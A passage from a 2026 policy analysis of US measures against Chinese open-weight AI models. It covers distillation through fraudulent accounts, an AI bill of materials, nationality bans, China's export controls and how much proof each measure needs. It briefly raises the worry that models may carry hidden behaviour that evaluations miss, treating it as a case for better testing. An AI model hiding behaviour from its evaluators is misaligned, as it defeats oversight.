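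Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives Airbnb as an example from the report. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host conversations a day. Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that the company had broken the law.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A telephone company depends on Huawei for parts and updates, while Airbnb's copies of Qwen would keep working if Alibaba disappeared. The committees are right that a renamed and modified model is harder to trace than a piece of equipment. They also argue that Chinese developers want users to stay dependent on them and have begun to charge for it. They cite new licences that make some large users negotiate separate agreements, but these licences affect future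 versions more than the copies companies already have.

The committees also conclude that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". If that is right, stopping that extraction would slow Chinese labs considerably. But nobody has measured how much worse the labs' models would have been without the outputs of American models. The committees also describe other advantages the labs have, including state investment and subsidised computing, which a crackdown on fraudulent accounts would not affect.

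The warning that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss is a reason for better tests, but it isn't evidence that a particular model has a hidden flaw. The same concern applies to any model whose training outsiders can't inspect.

The committees group their recommendations under five aims: building an American alternative, identifying which AI models are in use, sharing threat information, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 proposals, including systematic evaluation of Chinese models, an "AI bill of materials" and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

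The bill of materials is the most useful of these because it would list the models in a product without requiring anyone to decide in advance which are bad. A buyer could then act quickly if tests found a flaw or a court ruled against a developer. It would work for a leaked American model as well as a Chinese one. It would be less reliable for deliberately renamed models, unless buyers could check the records with lineage tests.

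A ban based on nationality is simpler to enforce but doesn't target either kind of wrongdoing. It would exclude a Chinese model whose developer had permission for all its training data, but allow an American model trained on a competitor's answers. Federal contractors could also break the ban unknowingly, since a programmer may not realize that a coding tool uses a Chinese model. The ban would be easier to justify if it covered only uses where a hidden flaw could do serious damage, such as controlling a power grid.

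Governments can also warn people. The three agencies' September advisory warned American developers about distillation, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would publicise the risks of Chinese open models while promoting American ones. A warning is easy to issue and correct. It should come with test results that readers can check, because a government promoting its own country's models has an interest in making foreign ones look dangerous.

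### China's position and the protection of incumbents

China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusations in July 2026. In September it said they lacked a legal basis and threatened countermeasures. After the DeepSeek order and the trade-secret sanctions, it accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It didn't specify the measures. It also urged the US to make good use of the two countries' official dialogue on AI.

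The ministry's legal objection has some merit, because no court has ruled on a distillation case like these. But laws on fraud and breach of contract already cover much of the alleged conduct, and adding a company to the Entity List has never required proof of a crime.

On 16 October, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts access through an API. If the final rules treat a public download as overseas deployment, Beijing could end some open releases that Washington cannot stop. Companies abroad would keep the versions they already have but might not get newer ones.

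Critics outside China can also argue that American restrictions protect expensive American developers from cheaper rivals. This has some support from the committees' findings that customers use Chinese models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the US has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want. If the government removed those models from the market, many customers would have to pay more. H.R. 8283 would also use sanctions to enforce closed American developers' terms of service, but would offer nothing to a foreign developer whose model an American company had distilled.

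The committees reply that the low prices don't result from fair competition, because Chinese developers cover heavy losses with money from state funds and state-owned shareholders. Subsidies may well justify a trade complaint, but they don't show that a lab distilled anything or that its model is dangerous. A government worried about prices should openly make its case on those grounds.

Measures aimed at deception are much easier to defend against the charge of protectionism than measures that apply to every Chinese model. A rule against fraudulent accounts doesn't stop anyone from selling a cheap model, or from distilling one whose licence allows it, so a competitor that followed the rule would lose nothing. Funding American open-weight models, as the committees also recommend, would give customers a cheaper alternative without taking one away.

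### How much proof each measure needs

The more a measure would hurt an innocent target, the more certain officials should be before they use it. Let *B* be the good it does when the target deserves it, *H* the harm it does when the target doesn't, and *p* the probability that the target deserves it. The measure is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

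Suppose wrongly blocking a safe model does 1 unit of harm, and blocking a dangerous one before publication prevents 3. Officials should block a model if they are more than 25% sure it is dangerous. Once copies are circulating, a block might prevent only 0.25 units of harm, and the required probability rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, and officials will disagree about the real ones. But the calculation shows why a release restriction needs to come early, and why a warning can rest on weaker evidence than an asset freeze.

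The kind of proof matters as much as the amount, since evidence of fraud and evidence of danger justify different measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Proof it should require |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to developers on preventing distillation | Advisory published; NIST guidance proposed | Evidence that the methods are in use; no need to identify a culprit |
| Public list of distillers | Proposed in H.R. 8283 | Logs linking the lab to deceptive querying, checked by someone other than the accuser, and a chance for the lab to reply |
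| Entity List action over distillation | Approved by a panel for DeepSeek but held back as of June | The same, plus evidence that the company directed the campaign |
| Asset freezes over distillation | Threatened in July; proposed in Congress | The same, plus evidence of serious harm; for a buyer of transcripts, proof that it knew how the seller got them |
| Trade-secret sanctions | In force against five companies over the Google case | Theft of an identified secret, preferably found by a court, and knowledge by anyone who benefited |
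| Limits on rented chips | In force since 19 November | Evidence that the chips matter to abilities the government has reason to limit; proof of distillation is neither needed nor enough |
| Restriction on publishing weights | No general US control in force | Tests after malicious fine-tuning that show a serious marginal risk, made before publication and open to quick review by a court |
| Ban on a hosted service in government | In force for DeepSeek in US civilian agencies | Evidence of where the data goes and who can demand it |
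| Ban on locally run weights in government | Included in the DeepSeek order; wider ban proposed | Tests of the actual version that show a flaw or hidden behaviour |
| AI bill of materials | Proposed | No accusation against any developer; a way to check that the records are accurate |
| Chinese controls on AI exports | Proposed on 16 October; other countermeasures threatened | Evidence that the technology is sensitive and not already public |
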